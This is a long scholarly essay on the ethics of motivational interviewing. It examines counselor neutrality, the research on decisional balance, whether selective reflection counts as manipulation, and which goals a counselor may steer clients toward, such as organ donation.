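Miller advises counselors who want to maintain equipoise to give both sides balanced attention in the questions, requests for more detail, affirmations, reflections and summaries that they would normally tilt toward one side. Elena, an invented example, is a 36-year-old client who can't decide whether to have a child. "When my sister hands me the baby, I don't want to give her back," she says. "Then I get home and it's quiet and I think, thank God."

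A counselor who wanted Elena to have a child would ask what it is like to hold the baby. A counselor in equipoise could say, "You don't want to give the baby back, and you're glad of the quiet when you get home." This reflection keeps Elena's two feelings in the order she gave them and as strong as she expressed them. In later reflections, the counselor should sometimes mention the quiet first, so that neither side always comes last.

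A neutral counselor should ask questions in matching pairs. If she asks, "What would be good about having a child?" she should also ask, "What would be good about not having one?" and follow each answer with the same "What else?" Small differences in wording can spoil the match. "What would be hard about having a child?" doesn't match "What would you miss out on if you didn't?" because missing out sounds like a loss that can't be made up for, while most people expect to cope with something hard. Similarly, the "yet" in "You don't have children yet" implies that the client will have them.

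If Elena rates the importance of having a child at 6, the counselor has to ask both why it isn't a 3 and why it isn't a 9, although MI counselors usually ask only the first question. The counselor might then ask Elena to rate the importance of staying childless in the same way.

Affirmations are easy to get wrong because they feel like kindness. "You'd be such a patient mother" pushes Elena toward having a child, even if the counselor means it sincerely. "You've thought about this honestly, even the parts that are awkward to say" affirms how she is deciding and favors neither answer. The counselor also shouldn't leave out an unwelcome fact to seem neutral. For example, Elena needs to take into account that fertility declines with age, and the counselor can use the elicit-provide-elicit sequence to share this too.

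Staying neutral is harder when a client's reasons are lopsided. Suppose Elena has given nine reasons for having a child and two against. If the counselor searches for seven more against, she is manufacturing doubt. If she follows Elena's lead, they will spend most of the hour on the reasons for having a child, as an MI counselor would do deliberately to steer Elena toward having one. Miller's instruction to explore both sides equally doesn't settle what "equally" means here. It seems fairest to ask about both sides with equal interest, then summarize the nine reasons for and two against that Elena gave, and then ask whether anything is missing from either list.

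### Where decisional balance came from

Miller recommends decisional balance as the tool for equipoise. The basic idea dates back at least to a 1772 letter from Benjamin Franklin to his friend Joseph Priestley, who had asked for advice on a difficult decision. Franklin left the choice to Priestley and suggested drawing a line down a sheet of paper and listing reasons for and against over three or four days. Priestley would then cross out reasons of equal weight, sometimes one against two, until he could see which side had more left. Franklin's method allows one side to win by a wide margin, as it would if Elena's nine reasons were all good.

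The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann turned this into a counseling procedure in 1977. Their grid had 16 cells. For each of two options, the client wrote down the gains and losses, both practical and in approval and self-respect, for the client and for other people. The counselor was supposed to stay neutral, and the procedure was meant to make the client less likely to regret the decision. Later researchers reduced the grid to four boxes, for the pros and cons of changing and of staying the same.

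Counselors then began using it to persuade people to change instead. Miller admits that he and Rollnick helped cause the confusion. Their textbook also recommends a similar technique, called a running head start, for clients who offer no change talk. The counselor asks what is good about drinking, for example, and then what is not so good about it. The good comes first because a client who has had a fair chance to defend the drinking may be readier to criticize it. Asking about both sides can therefore steer the client. Miller knows of no solid evidence that this technique works.

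### What the exercise does to drinkers and smokers

Miller and Rose reviewed all the research they could find on decisional balance as an intervention. Miller reports that among people who had not yet decided to change, decisional balance either made no difference or weakened their commitment. The only exception was a study in which the counselor then focused on the reasons for change. Miller has an interest in this conclusion because it favors MI over a rival procedure, but it also counts against advice in his own early textbooks.

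Collins and Carey (2005) tested decisional balance by itself in *Lack of Effect for Decisional Balance as a Brief Motivational Intervention*. They randomly assigned 131 students with risky drinking habits to a half-hour decisional balance discussion, a written version or an assessment alone. The groups did not differ in drinking or related problems after two weeks or six months, according to *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown*, a review of research on short counseling for drinkers.

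In 2006 Kate Carey and three colleagues tested adding the decisional balance exercise to MI in a much larger trial of 509 heavy-drinking students. Students had a basic motivational session, the same kind of session with the exercise added, or no session. Half of each group also gave a detailed account of their recent drinking, since that can reduce drinking by itself. After a month, the basic session had improved all the drinking measures beyond the effect of giving that account, but the session with decisional balance had not. Carey and colleagues suspected that the exercise had reminded students what they enjoyed about drinking.

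This is the best evidence that decisional balance can undo some of the benefit of MI. It isn't conclusive, because it relies on comparing each session with the control group. The same review of brief alcohol interventions reports that students in both groups maintained the reductions in risk they had achieved, so the exercise seems to have taken away an early advantage without ruining the session.

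In *Motivational interviewing and the decisional balance procedure for cessation induction in smokers*, Krigel, Grobe and colleagues (2017) assigned half of 82 college smokers who had no intention of quitting to one MI session consisting only of decisional balance, and the other half to health education. Afterward, the decisional balance group had a higher opinion of the advantages of smoking, and the health education group had a lower one (d = 0.5, 95% CI 0.1 to 1.0). Yet both groups smoked less and made more attempts to quit over the next four weeks, with no significant difference between them. Krigel and colleagues conclude that decisional balance may be counterproductive. The change in the smokers' opinions suggests this, but their behavior doesn't, although a trial of 82 people could have missed a modest difference.

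The effect of weighing pros and cons may depend on whether people have already made up their minds. In the four experiments of *Pre- versus postdecisional deliberation and goal commitment* (Nenkov and Gollwitzer, 2012), people weighed the good and bad consequences of pursuing one of their own goals. Those who were still undecided became less committed to it. Those who had already decided became more committed, apparently because they defended their decision by exaggerating its advantages. In another study, members of a fitness center, who had presumably already decided to get fit, kept up their attendance better if they weighed pros and cons by telephone than if they discussed smoking or did neither.

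Two correlational findings point the same way but deserve less weight. Miller describes a study of 659 problem drinkers who were drinking less a year after treatment. Those who said that weighing the pros and cons had helped them cut down had more than twice the risk of relapse in the following years. In Project MATCH, clients whose MI counselors spent more effort exploring ambivalence tended to drink more afterward, at least among outpatients. Both results could arise because people who are still wavering do more weighing and are also more likely to relapse, so the weighing itself may have done no harm.

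### The favorable studies

Apodaca and Longabaugh reached a more favorable conclusion in their 2009 review of how MI works. Of the specific techniques they examined, decisional balance had the strongest association with better outcomes. That finding came from two small studies with no comparison group.

In one study, by LaBrie and colleagues, male college students listed the pros and cons of drinking less, and they drank less over the next month. The exercise correlated .58 with outcome. Apodaca and Longabaugh list 30 participants, though the study's abstract mentions 47. The men did not change their condom use, which the exercise had not covered, so the conversation probably had some effect on their drinking. But after each man made his list, the interviewer asked him to say more about his most important reasons for cutting down. That is ordinary MI, which is why Miller treats the study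 as an exception.

The other study, by Strang and a colleague, involved 44 cannabis users, and the therapists themselves reported which techniques they had used. Of the seven techniques in the review's table, decisional balance correlated with better outcomes (.46), "decision-making" correlated with worse outcomes (−.42), and the other five showed no significant relation. With so many techniques and so few clients, this pattern could easily be due to chance. Therapists may also have used decisional balance more with clients who were already doing well.

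Later meta-analyses of programs for student drinkers haven't settled whether decisional balance helps. Sessions that included the exercise had smaller effects in one meta-analysis and larger effects in another, but two of the second's twelve studies turned out not to have used it, and nine others had designs that couldn't isolate its effect. The remaining study was Carey's trial, in which the exercise seemed to do harm. The randomized evidence is thin, but it is a better guide than the two favorable correlations. A counselor who wants an undecided drinker to cut down has no good reason to use decisional balance.

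Neutrality may also leave such clients worse off even without the exercise. In a trial in New Zealand, Sellman and colleagues added either MI or nondirective, Rogers-style counseling to the usual treatment for alcohol dependence. Six months later, the MI group had less heavy drinking than the nondirective group, which had done no better than people who received only the usual treatment. This is only one trial, and the two kinds of counseling may have differed in more than how directive they were. Still, a counselor who stays neutral out of respect for a dependent drinker's autonomy should consider that the drinker may do worse as a result.

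### Is decisional balance neutral?

Miller argues for decisional balance in equipoise on the grounds that it keeps the counselor from putting "a thumb on the scales". But if the exercise weakens the commitment of people who have not decided, it may itself bias the decision, because indecision usually favors the status quo. If Elena leaves the session less sure that she wants a child, she will go on not having one, and after a few more years she may no longer have the choice. A potential kidney donor who becomes less sure will probably not donate.

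A defender of the exercise can argue that neutrality concerns how the counselor behaves, so a fair discussion can change people's minds and still be neutral. Elena may have been keen to have a child because she had thought about her sister's baby but never about the lost sleep. If thinking about both makes her less keen, she is better informed, and nobody has pushed her. Similarly, a surgeon who explains the risks of an operation isn't biased against it just because some patients then refuse. On this view, the undecided people in Nenkov and Gollwitzer's experiments may have started out more committed than their reasons justified.

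This is a good defense of the counselor's conduct, but it doesn't show that the exercise is neutral. Asking for an equal number of pros and cons can give weak objections more attention than they deserve, especially if the client has already considered and dismissed them. It's also unclear how general the effect is, because the experiments measured commitment to a single goal. Someone choosing between two jobs might become less sure about both offers, which would be unhelpful but wouldn't favor either one.

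A counselor can reduce the bias by treating delay as one of the options. She might ask Elena what would be good and bad about still being undecided at 40. The question puts some pressure on Elena to decide, but it doesn't push her toward a particular decision. That pressure is acceptable if she came for help in deciding.

No one knows whether decisional balance helps people like Elena. Janis and Mann designed it to help people choose and to spare them regret, but Miller concedes that there is "curiously little experimental evidence" that it does either. Most of the trials involved drinking, smoking or exercise, where the researchers hoped for one outcome and counted anything else as failure. A more suitable trial would recruit people considering kidney donation and randomly assign them to decisional balance or to an equally long conversation without it. The researchers would record how many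 donated, how many declined and how many never decided, and ask all of them about regret a year later. If fewer people donated after decisional balance and those who declined did not regret it, the exercise would seem to prepare people well for a hard choice. If many who declined wished they had donated, it would be hard to keep calling the exercise neutral.

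## Is developing discrepancy a form of manipulation?

A counselor can have good reason to steer a client and still do it unfairly. Few people want a counselor to be neutral about a client's drunk driving, but most would object if she got him to stop by falsely telling him he had nearly hit a child. Critics suspect that motivational interviewing is unfair in a milder way, because the counselor chooses which of the client's words to repeat to him, usually without his noticing, and he leaves believing that he persuaded himself.

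### Three things the word can describe

In *Motivational Interviewing: III. On the Ethics of Motivational Intervention*, Miller (1994) starts with a therapist who thinks someone needs to change when that person disagrees. The therapist's possible responses range from passivity to coercion. Miller thinks ethical worries arise when the response seems wrong for the person's readiness to change, as when a family confronts a man without warning when he has barely thought about his drinking. He presents MI as a middle way between passivity and coercion because it appeals to something people value more deeply than the behavior.

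Miller's description is a better defense against the charge of coercion than against the charge of manipulation. A con artist manipulates people without using force, so a method halfway between passivity and coercion can still be thoroughly manipulative. The description also assumes that the value favoring change matters more to the client. That was true of Martin, who ranked dependability first, but a client who ranks "pleasure" and "excitement" highest in the card sort may value his evenings at the bar more than his health.

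Miller separated what "manipulative" describes from the blame it carries. "Thrifty" and "stingy" can describe the same shopper, but only "stingy" is a criticism. Miller suggested that people who call MI manipulative might be describing any of three things: that it changes behavior, that it does so in people who did not ask to change, or that it may work through processes clients don't readily notice.

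Counselors shouldn't be blamed for changing behavior, since a treatment that never did so would be useless. Influencing people who did not ask to change is more worrying, because they have had no reason to be on their guard. But hardly anyone minds when a doctor openly brings up blood pressure with a patient who came in about his knee. Working through processes that people don't notice comes closest to what the critics dislike, but many harmless influences also go unnoticed. For instance, a client may talk more freely because the counselor is warm, without realizing why.

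All three descriptions fit a con artist, but they also fit a woman who gets her frightened brother to see a doctor by asking him about his grandchildren. Miller's list therefore can't settle whether MI deserves blame, and a critic has to show more than that the method subtly influences reluctant people.

### Goals, means and a quarrel between schools

Two replies appeared in the same journal the following year. Withers (1995), in *Motivational Interviewing: A Special Ethical Dilemma?*, questioned whether the ethical issues in MI differ from those in other psychological therapies, and suggested distinguishing a therapy's goals from its means of reaching them. Under this distinction, a counselor could be right to want a man to stop driving drunk but wrong to lie to him to get him to stop.

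Other therapists certainly influence their clients at least as much as MI counselors do. But when a cognitive therapist disputes a client's belief that nobody likes him, as she may, he hears her do it and can answer back. Much of an MI counselor's influence comes from not responding to some of what the client says, which is harder for him to dispute. Rogers seems to have done this too, but MI counselors learn it as a skill.

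Seager (1995), in *Healing Psychology's Own Motivational Conflicts*, thought that Miller had persuasively defended MI against the charge of being "manipulative" in the pejorative sense. Seager saw the dispute as part of a long conflict between behaviorism and psychoanalysis, and suggested using motivational intervention to get the two schools to talk to each other. This view may have some merit, since "selective reinforcement" is an ordinary term to a behaviorist but can sound sinister to a psychoanalyst, even though psychoanalysts also choose which of a patient's remarks to interpret. But we can't determine from the conflict between the schools whether the client has a legitimate complaint.

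Miller (1995), in *The ethics of motivational interviewing revisited*, answered that it is difficult to judge a method apart from its goals and context, and that a clearer understanding of why MI works would help. The first point is only partly right, because some means are wrong in almost any context. A counselor who makes up a liver test result has wronged her client even if he badly needed to stop drinking. *From Persuasion to Partnership*, a 2026 review of MI in veterinary practice, treats the central question as how consciously the practitioner exercises influence and toward what ends. This also leaves out the means. Con artists are very conscious of their influence, so a counselor needs some standard for means as well. Miller was right, though, that a lot depends on why MI works, and much of the later argument is about that.

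### "No basis for MI to work"

Miller and Rollnick's main defense is that MI can only use motives the client already has. In the 2013 edition of their textbook, they write that "there is no basis for MI to work" unless the change is in some way consistent with the client's own goals or values. In their 2009 paper, they deny that MI is a way of "outwitting, or hijacking" anyone's motivation. They add that nobody can take away another person's power to choose, even in a concentration camp.

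The appeal to the client's own values is a strong argument against calling the technique manipulation. Reminding a man that he wants his son to rely on him is very different from selling him a fake investment, and friends often give each other such reminders. Even if the counselor leaves things out, the client acts for a reason of his own, which he will probably still recognize as his the next morning.

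Having the power to choose doesn't rule out manipulation, however, since the victim of a con artist also chooses to hand over his savings. Miller and Rollnick don't seem to think it does either, because in the same passage they call it unethical to use MI to sell a product. If MI could move people only toward what they considered good for them, it would be hard to see what was wrong with using it for sales.

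The words "in some way" weaken the defense further. Because "risk" is one of the values cards, a counselor would have some basis for talking many clients into something foolish. In *Ethical challenges in the Applications of Motivational Interviewing in HIV Care* (2020), Isra Black, a legal scholar, and Lisa Forsberg consider whether the defense would permit MI for any goal, on the grounds that it works only when the goal suits the client. They call that position "very ethically undemanding".

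The defense is also weakest for ambivalent clients, the people MI is meant for, because by definition they have their own reasons on both sides. Elena, who can't decide whether to have a child, values both her sister's baby and the quiet when she gets home, so a counselor could push her toward either decision without manufacturing a motive. The teenager who is content with using cannabis on Saturdays is better protected, at least if Miller and Rollnick are right about how MI works.

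### What one-sided listening can leave out

Black and Forsberg doubt that a client's values limit what a counselor can achieve. They suggest that reinforcing anything a person says in favor of a choice may move that person toward it, whether or not the remark expresses a deep value. They first raised the problem in *Would it be ethical to use motivational interviewing to increase family consent* (2014), which is about families deciding whether to donate a dead relative's organs.

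Black and Helgason (2018), in *Using motivational interviewing to facilitate death talk in end-of-life care*, add that drawing out one side of a person's ambivalence can play down good reasons on the other, so that the person never deliberates adequately. They discuss whether dying patients tell their families how ill they are. Suppose a woman with terminal cancer says that her sister deserves time to prepare, but also that her sister took over everything the last time someone in the family was ill. A counselor who wants her to tell her sister will reflect the remark about preparing and ask more about it. Her fear of losing control of her last months may be an equally good reason, but they might discuss it for only a few seconds.

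Both papers use the political theorist T. M. Wilkinson's definition of manipulation as intentional conduct that infringes a person's autonomy by "subverting and insulting their decision-making powers". Black and Forsberg claim only that MI may sometimes do this. They also think the risk can be worth taking when the benefit is large enough, as with encouraging people to keep taking HIV medication.

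A defender can reply that the counselor hasn't taken anything away from the dying woman, who mentioned her sister's behavior herself and will still remember it after the session. She also hadn't weighed everything fairly before she arrived. She may have spent weeks brooding on how bossy her sister is and hardly thought about what a sudden death would be like for her. An hour spent on the neglected side could help her think more clearly.

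This is a good reply when the counselor knows which side the client has neglected. But MI counselors favor change as a matter of method, whatever the client has already been thinking about. A drinker who lies awake every night over what he is doing to his children hasn't neglected the reasons to change. Before evoking such reasons, a counselor could ask what the client has already gone over many times. This would take a minute or two and make the selectiveness easier to justify.

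### Why it matters how MI works

A counselor can't easily lead clients far from their own concerns if the values account is right. Black and Forsberg have more reason to worry under the speech account, because most people can argue for almost anything with a little help.

Supporters of MI tend to defend the method with the values account and explain it with the speech account. *Motivational Interviewing: moving from why to how with autonomy support*, a 2012 article, presents the speech account as a core principle of the method. Miller and Rollnick's 2009 paper contains both accounts. To show that MI isn't a trick, they write that it cannot manufacture a motivation. Two pages later, to explain why counselors shouldn't seek out sustain talk, they write that clients are "literally talking themselves into change".

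Both statements can be true if people can talk themselves only into what they already half want. But Miller and Rollnick also think that eliciting sustain talk may strengthen it. If so, talking must itself influence people, both toward change and away from it, and a counselor who controls which side gets more talk has some of that influence.

The trials don't strongly support either the defense that MI works only through the client's values or the criticism that one-sided evoking moves clients whatever they value. A wider felt gap has seldom explained why clients drank less, and the amount of change talk hasn't predicted whether they would. The criticism does have some support from the large dissonance experiment, in which writing an essay moved people toward a position they had opposed.

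MI often fails even when proficient counselors deliver it, which suggests that it needs some motivation in the client to work on. Black and Helgason grant that this supports the defense a little, but point out that a method can fail to manipulate some people and still manipulate others. Even that small support is doubtful, because a weak manipulation would fail often, just as a respectful reminder would. Advertisements fail with most of the people who see them, and few would conclude that they work only through deeply held values.

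Following Black and Forsberg, Black and Helgason also observe that it is hard to tell whether MI manipulated a particular client without knowing what that client valued beforehand. A card sort could supply some of this information if the client completed it with someone other than the counselor, before the counselor began to steer the client. Researchers could then check whether the client's decision fitted the original ranking. In an ordinary session, the counselor who discusses the cards already has a change in mind, so the ranking is less useful as independent evidence.

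The small average effects of MI make widespread manipulation unlikely, but a few people may be affected more strongly. They are probably those most evenly divided about changing, for whom the reasons the counselor passed over matter most. A counselor can also be at fault for trying to manipulate someone and failing, just as someone who tries unsuccessfully to cheat a pensioner is still dishonest.

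A recording full of change talk does not prove that the client changed willingly, either. Amrhein's coding system gave a high score to strong statements such as "I need to stop." *Toward systematic integration between self-determination theory and motivational interviewing*, a 2012 paper, points out that a client can make such statements because of pressure, as when a smoker feels guilty about neglecting his health. *Self-determination theory in health care and its relations to motivational interviewing*, a comment from the same year, warns that practitioners who push for more change talk are likely to get worse results and leave patients with less autonomy. If the theory's prediction is right, counselors have a practical as well as an ethical reason to avoid the most manipulative use of the method.

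### Two reflections of the same remark

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, which affects how we should judge even a single reflection. Take the client who said of his drinking, "It's the only thing that relaxes me, but I can't keep turning up to work like this." The counselor could reflect both halves: "Nothing else relaxes you, and you can't keep turning up to work like this." Or she could say only, "You can't keep turning up to work like this." Both are accurate, but the second selectively leaves out what he said about relaxing.

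On one common view, which is close to Wilkinson's definition, manipulation bypasses or undermines a person's capacity to reason. The full reflection clearly doesn't do this. The selective one gives the client a true statement that bears on his decision, and if he thinks about it and concludes that his job matters more than relaxing, he has used his reason. But if he hears the statement again in the next question and in the summary, and it seems weightier only because he has heard it so often, then repetition has partly replaced his judgment. On this view, whether the selective reflection is manipulative depends on how it affects the client, so Miller was right to ask for a better understanding of the mechanism.

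The American philosopher Robert Noggle instead defines manipulation by what the influencer is trying to do. In his account, beliefs ought to fit the evidence, and desires and emotions ought to fit a person's reasons. To manipulate someone is to try to make his beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of such standards, as the influencer understands them. If the counselor thinks the client dwells on relaxing every evening and considers his job only when he is late for it, she can reflect the remark about work to give it the attention she thinks it deserves without manipulating him. The same words would be manipulative if she thought his need to relax was a serious reason, perhaps because nothing else had helped his anxiety, and left it out because it was inconvenient.

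On Noggle's account, counselors can usefully ask themselves whether they are directing the client's attention to what they honestly think matters most. But zealots can pass this test too easily. A counselor who believes that nobody has a good reason to drink can ignore all of a client's reasons for drinking and still pass. Black and Forsberg raise a similar problem about compassion in MI, since a well-meaning practitioner can still be mistaken about what is good for the client.

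Other philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence. The counselor hides something even in the full reflection, which includes both halves, if she deliberately ends on the reason for change. She hides more in the selective reflection, because the client probably takes it for ordinary listening and doesn't know how she chooses what to repeat. If this definition is right, one of Miller's three descriptions of MI, that it may work through processes people don't notice, comes close to an accusation of manipulation.

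The definition is too broad. It would apply to a teacher who praises a nervous pupil's best paragraph before mentioning the others, though the pupil has no real complaint. A narrower version would count only influence that has to stay hidden because the other person would resist or resent it if he knew. Under that version, most of what Martin's counselor did would not be manipulation. If he read a transcript with notes on her choices, he might be surprised that she passed over his work on purpose, but they had agreed to talk about the drinking. He might reasonably object, though, that she never told him she hoped he would cut down.

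### Defending the drinking on purpose

Miller's 1983 paper describes a harder case, in which the counselor voices the client's doubts about changing as if they were her own, without saying that she is playing a part, so that the client will answer with the reasons for change. Both this technique and SAMHSA's example of telling a drinker that he has to keep drinking use the client's tendency to argue back.

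If the counselor doesn't believe what she is saying, this is manipulation on Noggle's account, because she is trying to give the client a false belief about what she thinks. The pretense also has to stay hidden, because a client who knows she said "maybe drinking matters too much to you" only to make him disagree has little reason to argue with it. It is less clear whether the tactic bypasses his reason. Annoyance may start him talking, but he still has to come up with arguments, and they may be good ones. That doesn't excuse the pretense, because a lie can also make someone think hard.

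Miller and Rollnick wrote in 2009 that trainees sometimes arrive hoping to learn a trick, like the stereotypes of post-hypnotic suggestion or paradoxical intention, and that MI is quite the opposite. (In paradoxical intention, a therapist tells a patient to try to bring about what he fears.) This is hard to reconcile with the unannounced technique from 1983. Either the technique has no place in MI as they later described it, or MI includes at least one trick.

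A counselor can, however, voice a client's thinking without much pretense. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence*, a 2020 study of sessions with patients who had schizophrenia, includes an example of a therapist evoking change talk. A patient said they had stopped taking their medication because they felt fine, and the therapist, speaking as if for the patient, said "I'm cured." The patient objected that the medication was why they felt fine, and the therapist asked what it did. The therapist had finished the patient's thought and exaggerated it a little, which exposed the weak step in it. The patient could see that this was a guess about their own reasoning. It would have been much worse if the therapist had claimed to believe the patient was cured.

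In another exchange from the same study, the therapist asked why the physician considered the medication important. The patient answered that it was just for the illness, and the therapist replied, "So it does help you." The study treats this as an artificial attempt that elicited poor change talk. The therapist was certainly putting words in the patient's mouth, but did so openly. A more skillful therapist would have made the steering harder to see, so better training may make the ethical problem worse. Black and Forsberg assume competent practitioners throughout and still think that MI may manipulate people.

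A counselor can get much of the benefit of the 1983 technique honestly. If she really doubts that the client wants to stop, she can say so and let him correct her. If she has no such doubt, she can propose a role play in which she defends the drinking and he tries to talk her out of it. He would still have to find the arguments for change himself. It may not matter much if he knows the debate is staged, since having a choice about which side to argue made little difference in the dissonance experiment.

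### Would it help to tell the client?

Black and Helgason would permit a counselor to steer a dying patient toward telling his family only if she is open about her aims and methods and he consents. By that standard, Martin's counselor should have done more than ask permission to discuss his evenings. She could have said, "I think cutting down would be good for you. I'll be listening for your own reasons to do that, and I'll come back to them more than to your reasons not to. If I skip something that matters, please stop me."

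This takes about fifteen seconds and reveals most of what was hidden. Martin could decline, or hear the summary remembering that she chose what went into it. He also has a better reason to speak up when she asks what she has left out, because he knows she left something out deliberately.

Being open about the aim also keeps a counselor from accidentally breaking a promise of neutrality. Black and Helgason think that neutral counseling is, other things being equal, the better way to discuss whether to tell the family. But they compare it to walking a tightrope, and steering to crossing a shallow stream on stepping stones, where a mistake only means wet feet. A counselor who promises neutrality and then steers the patient, even unintentionally, violates the patient's autonomy. They therefore think it may be better overall for counselors who lack the skill to stay neutral to admit that they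 favor disclosure. However, a frightened patient who knows what her counselor favors may agree to it just to please the counselor.

Telling clients about the method doesn't fully resolve the concern about manipulation. Black and Helgason are not certain that consent makes manipulation permissible. Some people know that advertisers use beautiful actors to sell cars and want the car anyway. While Martin is thinking about his son, he can hardly keep track of which remarks the counselor passes over. If repetition gives a reason extra weight without Martin judging that the reason deserves it, a warning at the start may not stop that. And a client whom a court has sent to counseling may not feel free to refuse, so his consent counts for less.

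A counselor might prefer to explain the method afterward, when the explanation can no longer interfere with it, and ask whether the client minds. This is a weaker safeguard, because a man who has cut down will probably be glad he did, and if the session changed how he ranks his values, he will judge it by the new ranking. Grube's findings with students suggest that this can happen, at least for people who already see themselves in a way that favors the change. Clients who didn't change would be more impartial judges, but the counselor had less influence on them.

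Bem's theory implies that an explanation would weaken the effect, because a client who knows that the counselor is trying to draw out reasons to cut down should take his own reasons less seriously. Self-determination theory predicts something closer to the opposite, since a counselor who explains herself and stresses the client's choice helps him make the goal his own. The dissonance experiment counts somewhat against Bem's theory, but writing an assigned essay in a laboratory is very different from discussing one's own drinking with a sympathetic counselor.

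The trials of MI provide a little indirect evidence. People who volunteer for a trial usually sign a consent form, so many of the clients who drank slightly less after MI presumably knew they would be talking about their drinking, but few probably knew how the counselor would choose her reflections. A more direct test would take little effort. Counselors could give the fifteen-second explanation to a random half of their clients, and researchers could compare how much the two halves drank six months later.

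If developing discrepancy worked as well when counselors explained it to clients, counselors would have no good reason to hide the method. If it worked much less well, critics would have their best evidence yet that it is manipulative, because part of its effect would have depended on clients not knowing what the counselor was doing. Some counselors would then be tempted to say nothing in order to keep the larger benefit. Doctors face a similar choice about disclosing a drug's side effects, since some patients who hear about them decide not to take it. Most doctors disclose them anyway, and counselors who use clients' own values to steer them have at least as much reason to explain their method.

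## Toward which goals, and on whose behalf, may a counselor steer?

A counselor can explain her method, get her client's consent and still steer him toward a goal she should not pursue. Suppose Martin's counselor earned a fee for every drinker she sent to a private clinic. She could say exactly what she said before, and the clinic might even help him, but he would reasonably feel used if he learned about the fee.

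### Sales, hospital beds and research

Miller and Rollnick wrote in 2009 that it would be unethical to use MI to sell a product, fill private treatment beds or obtain consent to take part in research. People who agree may still benefit, since they may need the treatment or receive a trial drug that helps them. In the 2013 edition of the textbook, Miller and Rollnick acknowledge that selling can benefit both sides. They also note that a skillful salesperson already does much of what an MI counselor does. She forms a partnership with her customers, draws out their goals and values, and knows that the final decision is theirs. But she may do all this for the commission, a motive that compassion, as they define it, is supposed to rule out.

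Their ethical guidelines turn this into a more general rule. Strategic evoking, which means deliberately drawing out one side of a client's ambivalence, becomes less appropriate as the counselor's personal stake in the outcome grows. If she also has coercive power over the client, she shouldn't do it at all.

The 2002 edition applies this thinking to a psychiatric patient who could go home if he agreed to take his medication. The physician in charge asks a social worker trained in MI to persuade him, so that another patient can have the bed. Miller and Rollnick call this unethical because the staff have power over him and are heavily invested in one outcome. They consider it irrelevant whether leaving would also be good for him.

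This rule is stricter than one against steering for personal gain. The social worker earns nothing from an empty bed, and the next patient may need it badly. But the staff decide when this man leaves, so he can't easily tell whether "What might be good about taking it?" is a question or a condition of discharge. Staff who are short of beds are also poor judges of his reasons for refusing, such as side effects, and a social worker using strategic evoking would pass over those reasons.

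One objection is that the patient may fare worse without MI. Black and Forsberg point out that a fair judgment compares MI with what would happen otherwise. Here, that may be a physician telling him he will stay until he swallows the pills, which is harsher, but at least he can see the pressure and complain about it. It would be better for someone with no say over his discharge, and no stake in freeing up his bed, to discuss the medication with him.

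A personal stake in the outcome can cause trouble even when it is unselfish. In Miller and Rollnick's *Understanding Motivational Interviewing*, a set of answers to readers' questions, Miller responds to a question about using MI with a two-year-old. He says he listens to his own children but avoids the evoking part of MI with them, "let alone my spouse", because he isn't detached enough from how their lives turn out. Rollnick agrees that parents are too invested to use MI to change a child's behavior, but he sees no problem if the aim is to help the child grow and thrive. Most parents, however, have firm ideas about what thriving involves. A mother who wants her son to give up cannabis for his own sake may be less likely than others to notice that he has a good reason to disagree.

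The rule can't require indifference, since a compassionate counselor cares what happens to her clients, and every paid counselor has some stake in the results. It makes more sense to treat a stake as a reason for caution than as proof that the goal is wrong. In the 2013 edition, Miller and Rollnick also ask counselors to know their own hopes for a client and be honest about them. Miller says that when people walk into a smoking clinic, it's "no secret" what the staff want. But clients often don't know what stake the staff have in the results. A man who enters a private alcohol clinic knows that the staff want him to drink less, but he probably doesn't know whether they get a bonus if he stays another month.

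### Can the spirit of MI choose the goal?

The guidelines cover when a counselor should distrust herself, but she also needs to know which goals are worth pursuing. Black and Forsberg argue that she can't determine this from compassion or respect for autonomy, two parts of the spirit of MI. They ask what in the method would stop someone from using it to get migrants to accept their own deportation.

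On their account, respect for autonomy permits too much steering. A bookmaker could use MI to encourage a thrill-seeker to place bets that might win him a fortune but will probably lose him a lot of money. The gambler wants the excitement, so the bookmaker is helping him get what he wants. Respect for autonomy also rules out steering that may be right, such as steering someone toward warning a sexual partner about HIV when he would prefer not to.

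A requirement of compassion would rule out steering by the bookmaker, who is after the gambler's money, but not by an oncologist who sincerely but wrongly believes that another round of chemotherapy is best for a patient. Combining compassion with respect for autonomy doesn't solve the problem either. If the oncologist is right about the chemotherapy but the patient has thought it over and doesn't want it, compassion is a reason to steer her toward treatment and respect for autonomy is a reason not to. The spirit of MI doesn't establish which should prevail.

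A defender of MI has good answers to some of this. Black and Forsberg treat respect for autonomy as giving people what they want, whereas Miller and Rollnick mean recognizing that people have the right and the capacity to direct their own lives. Recognizing this gives a bookmaker no reason to encourage a bet. The 2013 edition also quotes the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm's view that respect implies "the absence of exploitation", and the bookmaker is clearly exploiting the bettor.

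The example of the mistaken oncologist is weaker than it looks, because people can misapply any moral principle. MI at least gives her a way to find out that she is wrong. She is supposed to understand how the patient sees her situation and treat the patient as the expert on her own life. If she did this before steering, she would often learn why the patient would rather stop. A patient who has firmly decided against treatment isn't ambivalent, so the oncologist has no unresolved conflict to work on.

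That last answer would be more convincing if MI were only for ambivalent people, but Miller also wants counselors to create some ambivalence in clients who have none. A larger gap in the defense is that the spirit of MI concerns only the two people in the conversation. A counselor who follows it perfectly still doesn't know how much weight to give the interests of a sexual partner, a stranger waiting for a kidney or the victim of a future burglary. Miller and Rollnick could reply that the spirit describes how to treat a client and was never meant to rank everyone's interests. That is reasonable, but they would be conceding Black and Forsberg's main point that a counselor has to justify the goal on other grounds.

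Black and Forsberg suggest considering the expected benefit to the client and others, how well the intervention is likely to respect autonomy, and the social and institutional setting. They add that individual practitioners and institutions shouldn't make this decision alone. These considerations are too general to settle a case by themselves, and people who agree on them can still disagree about whether to steer a grieving family.

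### Asking a family for organs

When someone who could donate organs dies in a hospital, staff usually discuss donation with the family. Patients on the waiting list benefit if the family agrees, and some will die without a transplant. The health service chose the goal of donation, but the clients, in MI's terms, are the family, who have just lost someone and may have only hours to decide.

Black and Forsberg asked in 2014 whether staff could ethically use motivational interviewing to increase family consent to organ donation. They thought it unrealistic to expect the staff who have these conversations to be skilled enough for neutral counseling, the obvious alternative. This argument is less decisive than it may seem, because staff who can't keep a conversation balanced can still ask for a decision, answer questions and leave the family alone to talk, though they shouldn't promise balance.

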